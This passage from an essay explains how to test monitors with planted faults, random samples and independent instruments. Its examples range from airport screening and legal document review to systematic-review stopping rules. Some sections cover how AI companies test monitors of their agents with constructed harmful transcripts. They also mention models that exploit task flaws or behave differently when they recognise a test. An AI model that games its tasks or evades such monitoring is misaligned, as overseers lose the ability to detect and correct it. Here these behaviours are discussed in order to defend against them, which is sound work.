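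Airport security screeners search X-ray images for bombs and weapons that hardly ever appear. In threat image projection, a computer inserts a prerecorded image of a threat into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system shows whether it was artificial, and if so, the screener examines the image again without it. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

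A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats that the screener detects. Under European Union rules, a screener at many airports whose hit rate is too low has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The projections are also meant to improve detection, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared these scores with a more realistic test. They had four years of data from a European airport, with about 1.2 million projections and 728 screeners, and the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past security in their baggage. Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the hit rate raised the odds of detecting a real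 item by nearly half.

But the scores on projected threats overstated how well screeners detected real items, for which the average hit rate in covert tests was only 79%. If an airport's screeners detect 90% of projected threats and 79% of real ones, managers who rely on the projections will expect 10 misses in every 100 real threats instead of 21. The covert tests also use planted items, so they too may differ from a real attack.

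Some of the projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 images from an airport's machines. The screeners judged 34% to contain visible flaws or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) reported a later experiment with 83 other screeners, who detected threats more easily when they lay at an odd angle to the other items. The researchers estimate that removing this flaw, which affected about one image in six, would raise the share of projected threats missed at that airport only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

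Planted faults can also become less informative with repeated use. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate for projected threats rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images and the airport replaced as few as 10% a year. The data don't show which explanation is right. As more screeners approached a perfect score, they also became harder to tell apart, and the number of projections needed per screener for a reasonably consistent ranking roughly doubled, from 93 to 189.

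Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback carries its own risk, because screeners who encounter only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has projected nothing.

### Proof tests of safety equipment

A pressure switch that shuts down a pump in a chemical plant may go years without being triggered. If the switch seizes, nobody will notice until the pressure rises and the pump keeps running. Engineers therefore run regular proof tests, in which they simulate the dangerous condition and check that the equipment responds.

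Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and a proof test every *T* years finds and repairs all of them. A failure then lasts half an interval on average, so the equipment is out of action for a fraction of about

λT/2

of the time. With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, this is 1%.

Many proof tests cover only part of the equipment. A technician may feed an electrical signal into the control unit in place of the sensor's reading. This tests the control unit and the shutdown but does not reveal a blocked pipe leading to the sensor. If the yearly test misses 10% of failures, and these last until an overhaul every ten years, they disable the equipment for 0.1 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 1% of the time. The failures the yearly test finds add 0.9%, for a total of 1.9%. Monthly testing would cut the 0.9% to less than 0.1% but leave the 1% unchanged. Applying real pressure at the far end of the pipe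 would include the pipe in the test.

### Alerts that fire constantly

An alarm channel can also fail unnoticed. Some operators of computer systems therefore set up an alert whose condition is always true, so their monitoring software sends it every few minutes. A separate service receives these messages and, like a watchdog timer, notifies a person if they stop. It can thus detect a crashed monitor or a broken network connection before the next real emergency.

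The receiving service has to run on separate equipment from the monitor, or one failure could stop both. The constant alert should also take the same route as urgent alerts. If it goes to a chat room while urgent alerts go out by telephone, nobody will notice when the telephone connection fails.

The constant alert needs no fault to trigger it, so it cannot show whether the other alerts have sensible conditions. To test those conditions, engineers have to cause a fault, for example by shutting down a server. *Fault-Based Testing* describes similar methods for hardware, such as forcing a pin on a chip to a fixed voltage or exposing a running system to heavy-ion radiation.

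### Constructed transcripts for AI monitors

Some AI companies use planted faults to test the monitors that watch their own agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. At both companies, separate AI models review transcripts of work that agents have done inside the company and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers decide how to respond. To test these monitors, the companies construct transcripts that contain harmful actions and check whether the monitors flag them.

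GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of this monitoring from the published figures. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed transcripts, but not how many of these reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard some. Suppose a monitor reads 80% of the agents' work and flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it reads. If the filters pass on 70% of those and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive, the company detects 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 45% of harmful transcripts, about half the monitor's 90% flagging rate.

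OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. In the earlier example of easy and hard faults, a second monitor misses 7.5% of the faults that the first one caught, but 32.5% of those that the first one missed.

GovAI recommends that companies publish several more figures:

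- the share of agents' output that they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of constructed transcripts that reach human reviewers
- the share of these that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the detection rates are informative only if the constructed attacks resemble real ones. That resemblance is harder to check than at an airport, where Buser and colleagues could compare projected threats with real objects in real bags. Constructed transcripts may also overstate how well a monitor will review work by its own model, because models can judge examples from other sources better than their own work.

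### When the planter has the same blind spot

The main objection to planted faults is that the planter may share the monitor's blind spot. If the planter has never seen the word "wastage", all ten planted reports will use familiar words, and the agent will find all of them whether the archive holds 20 reports on "wastage" or none. The test therefore provides no information about the "wastage" reports, by the indistinguishability argument. The risk is greatest when the same language model runs the agent and writes the planted reports, because it will probably use the same synonyms in both tasks.

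Whoever plants the faults may also share the monitor's standards. In Liu's test, for example, most of the planted faults broke requirements that the checking program already enforced.

Language models can write realistic faults. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluated mutants against 851 real Java bugs and found a real-bug detection rate of 76% for mutants written by language models and 44% for those made by fixed rules. However, more of the models' mutants failed to compile, duplicated others or left the program's behaviour unchanged. The objection also remains even if the models' mutants are realistic on average, because a model that writes both the tests and the mutants may overlook the same kind of fault in each.

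One reply is to take faults from past incidents, so that nobody has to imagine them. Just and colleagues did this, but it took a lot of work. They started with 1,179 corrections and could reproduce and isolate only 357 faults. Reproducing faults can be even harder in machine learning. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a study whose researchers could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections. Past incidents also include only faults that somebody noticed. If nobody has ever complained about a missing report on "wastage", the company's records will not contain that fault.

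Another option is to have outsiders write the faults. A retired inspector from the firm the company bought would routinely use the word "wastage". An outsider without that experience might not help, since programmers at two universities made some of the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Andrews's result suggests that outsiders may also write faults that are harder to detect than real ones.

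A company can also collect errors that the agent itself has made. An inspector could check some of the agent's finished searches, and the company could then test whether the next monitor marks them complete. These errors are more realistic than invented ones, and they do not overstate a self-monitor's ability as errors from other sources can. But the inspector needs a reference to find the errors, and the collection becomes outdated when the agent changes.

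### What a passed test supports

If a monitor reports every planted fault, then it was running, it received evidence of those faults, and its reports got through. The company can conclude more if it plants more faults. A monitor that misses more than 3% of such faults has less than a 5% chance of reporting 100 out of 100. For ten out of ten, the corresponding figure is 26%, so a monitor with a perfect score could still miss a quarter of similar faults. The test sets no limit on the miss rate for kinds of fault that nobody planted.

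A failed test can be more useful than a passed one, particularly if the company records the results by type of fault. In the archive, an overall score of eight out of ten suggests that some reports are missing. The search found all eight planted reports with familiar words and neither of the two with "wastage", which also shows where to look. Searching for "wastage" returns the two planted reports and the 20 real ones. After that, the company needs new planted reports, because the old ones test only for a gap it has already closed.

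## Checking a monitor with random samples and different instruments

A planted fault tests a monitor only for kinds of error that somebody thought of. To find the others, the company can collect evidence that the agent did not select, either by reading a random sample of what the agent left out or by measuring the same thing with an instrument that works differently.

### A random sample of the archive

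When the agent stops with 80 reports, 9,920 remain in the archive, and 20 of these are the relevant reports on "wastage". Suppose the company picks 300 of the remaining reports at random for an inspector to read. Every report has the same chance of selection whatever words it contains, so the agent's vocabulary has no influence on the sample. But the sample can still miss all 20 by luck. Each relevant report stays out of it with a probability of 1 − 300/9,920, or about 97%, so the probability that all 20 stay out is about

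0.97^20 ≈ 54%.

A clean sample, one with no relevant reports, therefore proves little at this size. To see how much it proves, let *q* be the share of the remaining reports that are relevant. A sample of *n* reports is clean with a probability of about (1 − *q*)^*n*. The largest *q* that keeps this probability at 5% or more is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 reports, this is about 1%, or 99 of the 9,920. The company can be 95% confident that no more than 99 relevant reports are missing, but if 99 were missing, recall would be only 45%.

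| Reports read at random | Chance of a clean sample when 20 are missing | Missing reports a clean sample still allows | Recall in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54% | 99 | 45% |
| 750 | 21% | 40 | 67% |
| 1,500 | 4% | 20 | 80% |
| 3,000 | less than 0.1% | 10 | 89% |

Even if at least 99% of the unread reports are irrelevant, most of the relevant ones may still be unread, because only 1% of the whole archive was relevant to begin with. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) give the same warning in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could still be as low as 50%.

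They also prove that a company must read excluded items to put a useful limit on what its search missed. Labels on the items the search returned cannot set that limit, however many there are. Their proof is a form of the indistinguishability argument, with the search results in place of the log.

A second theorem shows that, to rule out *m* missing items among *N* excluded ones, any procedure with a valid guarantee has to examine a number of excluded items proportional to *N*/*m*, even if it chooses each item based on what it found in earlier ones. At 95% confidence, a plain random sample needs about 3*N*/*m* items. For the archive, that is 3 × 9,920/20 ≈ 1,500 reports. At a minute per report, an inspector would need 25 hours, compared with 165 hours for all 9,920.

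### What to do when the sample finds something

The inspector will often discover the missing word well before report 1,500, because one report on "wastage" is enough to reveal it and the first turns up after about 470 reports on average. The agent can then search for "wastage" and find the other 19.

The company cannot use the old sample to confirm that the improved search is complete, because that sample tests only for a gap the company has already closed. A used set of planted reports has the same limitation. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the search to be final before anyone looks at the labels used to certify it. If the company changes the search in response to those labels, it needs a fresh sample or a procedure that allowed for repeated tests from the start.

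A company can also sample more heavily where it suspects a gap. Suppose 500 of the remaining reports come from the firm it bought, and the inspector reads 150 of these and 150 of the others. If all 20 reports on "wastage" came from that firm, the chance of missing them all falls from 54% to less than 0.1%, with no extra reading. The inspector doesn't need to know the word, only that the firm might have done things differently. But if the 20 reports were among the other 9,420, the chance of missing them all would rise to 73%, so extra sampling of suspected gaps works best as an addition to a random sample of everything.

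### Elusion tests in legal document review

In American lawsuits, each side may have to hand over every document that is responsive, meaning relevant to the other side's requests. Companies search millions of emails for these, often using software that learns from lawyers' decisions and chooses which documents to show them next. The other side cannot see what the search missed, but it can ask for an elusion test, in which the searching party reviews a random sample of the null set. The law firm Sidley defines the null set as the documents that matched no search term plus those that reviewers judged not responsive.

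Some parties have resisted sampling the null set. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the defendants preferred to discuss extra search terms if the plaintiffs believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs would then have had to notice a gap in documents they had never seen. The court found a random sample of the null set reasonable and proportional to the case.

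A detailed protocol appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). When a party has used learning software, it draws 3,000 documents at random:

- 500 that the review identified as responsive
- 500 that human reviewers rejected
- 2,000 that the software excluded from human review

An expert on the case then judges all 3,000 documents mixed together, without knowing which group each came from or what anyone had decided about it. This blinding prevents incorporation bias. The party scales up the number of responsive documents in each sample to the size of its group, then divides the estimated number of responsive documents it had found by the estimated total.

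ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document searches, gives an example of why the protocol covers all three groups. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and nobody has read the other 4 million. In a sample of 2,000 unread documents, 40 are responsive, which suggests that the search missed 80,000. Recall then seems to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two groups show that only 90% of the documents marked responsive are responsive, and so are 40% of those marked not responsive. The reviewers therefore found 225,000 responsive documents and wrongly rejected 300,000. With the 80,000 unread ones, the total is 605,000 (ACEDS prints 530,000, which does not match its own figures), and recall is 37%. Sampling only the unread documents measures what the software missed but not the reviewers' mistakes.

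Under the court's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the figure is not decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat others.

The protocol covers only documents that remain after keywords or other filters are applied, and assumes that this collection is complete. If a party's keywords removed every document that mentions "wastage", none of the 3,000 sampled documents can contain the word. In another case, over a neck-worn fan, a 2023 order quoted by FindLaw tested the keywords by requiring a sample of the documents that matched none of certain search queries. The archive's owner should likewise draw its sample from a list of everything filed, not through the agent's search index.

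Lawyers have often chosen a sample size by custom. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that stating the margin and confidence level adds little to "a random sample of size 2,400". The margin is also misleading for rare items, because it describes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. Two per cent of the archive's unread reports is 198, nearly twice the number of relevant reports in the whole archive, but a sample of 2,399 with no relevant reports would limit the number missed to about 12.

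### A statistical stopping rule for systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the research on a question, such as whether a drug works. Researchers search databases with broad terms, then screen thousands of titles and summaries by hand. Many now use software that puts the most promising records first, and they must decide when to stop reading. A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. The archive's stopping monitor uses almost exactly this rule.

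Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a rule based on a random sample. At some point the reviewers abandon the software's ranking and read the remaining records in random order. They then test the hypothesis that they have missed their target for recall. If they found *r* relevant records before sampling and *k* in the sample, and the target is τ, the smallest number of relevant records that could have remained at the start of sampling if they have missed the target is

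K = ⌊(r + k)/τ − r + 1⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. They may stop when a sample with *k* or fewer relevant records would be improbable if *K* had remained.

Confirming a high recall takes far more reading than discovering a large gap. For the archive, with *r* = 80, a target of 95% and a clean sample, *K* is 5, because five missing reports would reduce recall to 80/85, or 94%. If five were missing, the probability of a clean sample would fall below 5% only after reading about 4,470 reports, or 45% of those remaining.

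Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated their rule on 21 collections from finished reviews, where the relevant records were already known. With a target of 95% recall, the rule stopped too early in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of runs. In one collection, the reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant records with 5,029 still unread. They had reached 95% recall, but to confirm it they had to rule out three or more relevant records among those unread. By the formula above, that takes a clean sample of about 3,200.

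Their paper also tests a version that takes less work, which treats the latest records in the software's ranking as if they were a random sample. It saved 17% and stopped too early in only 1% of runs. It assumes that records high in the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as those further down. That assumption would fail if the software ranked the reports on "wastage" last. After about 4,500 irrelevant reports in ranked order, this version would certify 95% recall while true recall was still 80%. A true random sample of that size would have contained about nine of the missing reports.

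### Later tests of stopping rules

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method never stopped before reaching its target. But with a target of 95%, reviewers would have read on average another 34% of the records that remained after they reached the target before the method stopped. Rules that count irrelevant records in a row achieved an average recall of 34%. Repke and colleagues noticed that a search often finds nothing for a while before reaching a new cluster of relevant records, and most rules stop during that gap.

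Müller-Hansen co-wrote both papers, as the later one discloses. The simulations applied the rules to records in ranked order, so they support using the less laborious version on typical collections but do not show what happens when a ranking hides a whole group. The study also left out collections in which less than 1% of the records are relevant, where stopping is hardest.

In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) tested three simple stopping rules in 35,000 simulated screenings of five collections and found all three unreliable. In a collection of 2,873 studies, the longest gap between two relevant ones averaged 31% of the collection, or about 900 studies, so stopping after 50 irrelevant studies in a row would usually have ended the search too soon. The researchers also mention a real review of 35,353 studies that stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. The reviewers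 later found more relevant studies among those they had not screened.

Many researchers do not report how they decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews that had excluded studies automatically, and 57 of them did not state a stopping criterion. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, say every stopping rule should specify a recall target and a confidence level. They also reject settings that users could choose well only if they already knew the result, such as the number of irrelevant records in a row after which to stop.

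### When people check only what the test flagged

Many organisations check only the cases that a monitor flags. They then learn how many alarms were justified, but almost nothing about the cases the monitor missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive first test.

The earlier blood test is positive for 60 of 100 ill patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones. Suppose doctors verify all 150 patients with a positive test and a random 85 of the 850 with a negative one, and find that four of those 85 are ill. If they count only the verified patients, the test seems to detect 60 of 64 ill patients, a sensitivity of 94%, and to clear only 81 of 171 healthy ones, a specificity of 47%. Both figures are wrong because the verified group includes every positive patient but only a tenth of the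 negative ones.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction method in 1983. It applies the share of ill patients among the verified negatives, 4/85, to all 850 negatives, which gives 40 missed patients. This yields the correct sensitivity, 60/100 or 60%, and the correct specificity, 810/900 or 90%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the doctors' choice of whom to verify is unrelated to who is ill, except through recorded facts that the calculation can include. If they chose the 85 because those patients looked unwell, the estimate of missed patients would be too high. If they verified no negative patients, there would be nothing to scale up. The estimate also rests on only four cases, so allowing for chance, the number of missed patients could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 99, and the sensitivity anywhere from 85% down to 38%.

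A company that monitors AI agents can apply the same method to finished work. If reviewers examine every flagged run and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, they should count each error they find in the unflagged sample ten times.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Mills's estimate works like the tagging of fish, a method that ecologists call capture-recapture. The method also works with two searches of an archive, where the reports that both searches find take the place of the tagged fish in the second catch. Suppose the first finds *n*₁ relevant reports, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both. If the searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first one's reports as of all relevant reports, so *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, and

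N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two agents with the same vocabulary search the archive for a limited time. They find 70 and 72 reports, with 63 in common, so the estimated total is 70 × 72/63 = 80. This is the correct number of reports that can be found with their vocabulary, but it leaves out the 20 on "wastage".

If the company replaces the second agent with a program that ignores the text and looks for falling wall thickness in the inspectors' measurements, the program finds 60 relevant reports, 42 of which the first agent also found. The estimate is then 70 × 60/42 = 100. The program is the weaker searcher of the two, but this estimate is right because the program is equally likely to find a report whichever word the inspector used. The company can also see that the estimates of 80 and 100 cannot both be right, and the lower one suggests that the two agents share a gap.

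Dependence between the searchers biases the estimate in a predictable direction. If reports that are hard for one searcher to find are also hard for the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Correlated misses make two monitors worse than they seem for the same reason. If each searcher is strong where the other is weak, the estimate is too high. At the extreme, a second agent that searches only for "wastage" finds none of the reports the first found, so the formula divides by zero. Even with independent searchers, the estimate of 100 could easily have come out at 90 or 110 by chance.

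Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, use a related method to decide when reviewers can stop screening documents, with an ensemble of ranking models in place of the two searchers. The method performed well on several collections in their simulations. But investigators usually first select the candidate documents with a keyword search, and the ranking models can't find any document that the search missed.

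### The speed of light and the early neutrinos

Physicists' instruments have sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with more accurate later values, and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times the stated uncertainty. Around 1950, measurements with microwaves, a quite different method, gave values close to the modern one.

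One possible reason for such errors is that physicists look hard for mistakes when a result is surprising and stop looking when it matches the accepted value. They are then using the accepted value as a monitor to decide when to stop checking, and each new measurement inherits some of the bias of earlier ones.

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had arrived from the CERN laboratory 730 kilometres away about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result was based on about 15,000 neutrinos, so chance could not explain it. That autumn, the physicists repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got nearly the same result, which ruled out a mistake about when the neutrinos had left.

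Both measurements used the same timing equipment. A loose fibre-optic cable delayed the time signal to OPERA's clock by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early. A second fault, in the clock itself, partly cancelled the first. Measuring more neutrinos could not have revealed either fault, because both affected every measured arrival time.

The team running ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam with its own equipment and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within the margin of error. This showed that something was wrong with OPERA's measurement. Physicists also compared OPERA's clock with that of a third detector, LVD, by looking at other particles that had passed through both. The comparison showed that the problem had begun in 2008, when the difference between the two clocks shifted by about 73 nanoseconds.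 The difference returned to normal at the end of 2011, when the OPERA team corrected the cable.

### Different instruments for AI agents

A company can check an agent with several kinds of instrument, each of which removes some of the dependence and leaves the rest.

| Instrument | What it makes more independent | What it may still share with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | Part of the judgement | The log, the instructions and much of the training text |
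| A fixed program that checks the result | The judgement | The evidence, and a standard that omits a requirement |
| A person who reads the log | The judgement, if the log does not mislead them | The evidence |
| A person who inspects the outcome | The evidence and the judgement | A mistaken description of the task |

Using a model from a different developer is the easiest change to make, but often the smallest. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. A second model can still expose some errors, but a company cannot tell from such general measurements how much a particular model will add to its own monitoring.

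A company can use a random sample to measure how many more errors it would catch with a second monitor. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen finished tasks and find errors in 100, of which the company's current monitor caught 60. Candidate A, which is closely related to the current monitor, catches 65 of the errors, but only 8 of those are new. Candidate B, from a different developer, catches 50, of which 20 are new. The company would therefore catch 68 errors in all by adding A and 80 by adding B. If it compared the candidates only on overall accuracy, it would choose A, but B is the better purchase unless it raises so many false alarms that reviewers stop paying attention to it.

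Checks on the outcome and fixed programs, such as the one in evidence-carrying termination, can differ from the agent more than another model does. For example, an inspector who visits a pipe has evidence that isn't in any log.

The same sampling methods apply when software retrieves passages for a language model to use in an answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest randomly sampling pairs of a question and a passage the software did not retrieve for it, then checking whether the passage was needed. This measures what the retrieval left out, but a separate check is needed to show whether the model made good use of the passages it received.

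*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that draws on interviews with 25 experts, examines how such checks might weaken over time. It describes oversight techniques as layered defences and concludes that oversight now relies on properties of AI systems that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read. This text helps reveal when a model exploits a flaw in its task, or recognises a test and behaves differently. If future models stopped reasoning in readable text, monitors would lose evidence and test results would become harder to trust at the same time. Two layers that depend on the same property can therefore fail together, even if different teams built them. A company can look for such pairs by listing what each layer depends on, then removing one item at a time in a test and recording which layers miss the errors.

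Evaluators can also depend on the people they evaluate. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the same competitive pressures shape AI systems and the tests that certify them. It recommends using several evaluators with different incentives and having tests expire unless they are revalidated. The essay gives examples but does not measure how much this would help.

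### The cost of independence

Random samples have to be large to catch rare errors. If one run in 1,000 contains a serious error, a company has to check about 3,000 unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. When a single error could do great harm, checking a sample afterward may also be too late to prevent it. Planting faults takes less work and lets the company test in advance whether the monitor catches known kinds of error.

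How certain a result needs to be depends on how it will be used. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied reviews that ask whether a medical test is accurate enough to be useful. Their better rule stops the search when the estimated accuracy is clearly above or below the required level. On 135 questions, it saved 74% to 85% of the reading and led to the same decision as the full evidence in 93% to 97% of cases, although the reviewers had found only 31% to 42% of the relevant studies. The rule suits a question about an average, provided that the missing studies do not tend to show the opposite result, but it does not suit the archive, where any missing report may describe a pipe that needs repair.

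The reference can also be wrong. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* points out that the human decisions researchers use as the right answers probably contain mistakes, because screeners get tired and tend to include too much. When relevant items are rare, even a few false alarms in the reference can greatly inflate the estimate of how many were missed. Suppose an inspector reads 1,500 of the archive's unread reports and wrongly marks 0.5% of the irrelevant ones as describing corrosion. The sample contains about three relevant reports, and the inspector adds seven or eight false ones. Scaled up to all the unread reports, this gives an estimate of about 70 missing reports instead of 20. A second inspector can correct most of this error in ten minutes by rereading only the reports that the first one marked.

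The inspector's misses are harder to correct, because they are among nearly 1,500 reports that nobody marked. If the inspector recognises 80% of relevant reports, finding none in a sample of 1,500 is consistent with up to 25 missing reports, rather than 20. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees assume perfect labels, and their extension to imperfect labels requires a known minimum for the share of relevant items that the reader recognises. If the inspector does not know that "wastage" means corrosion, that share is zero for the missing reports, and even reading the whole archive would not reveal them.
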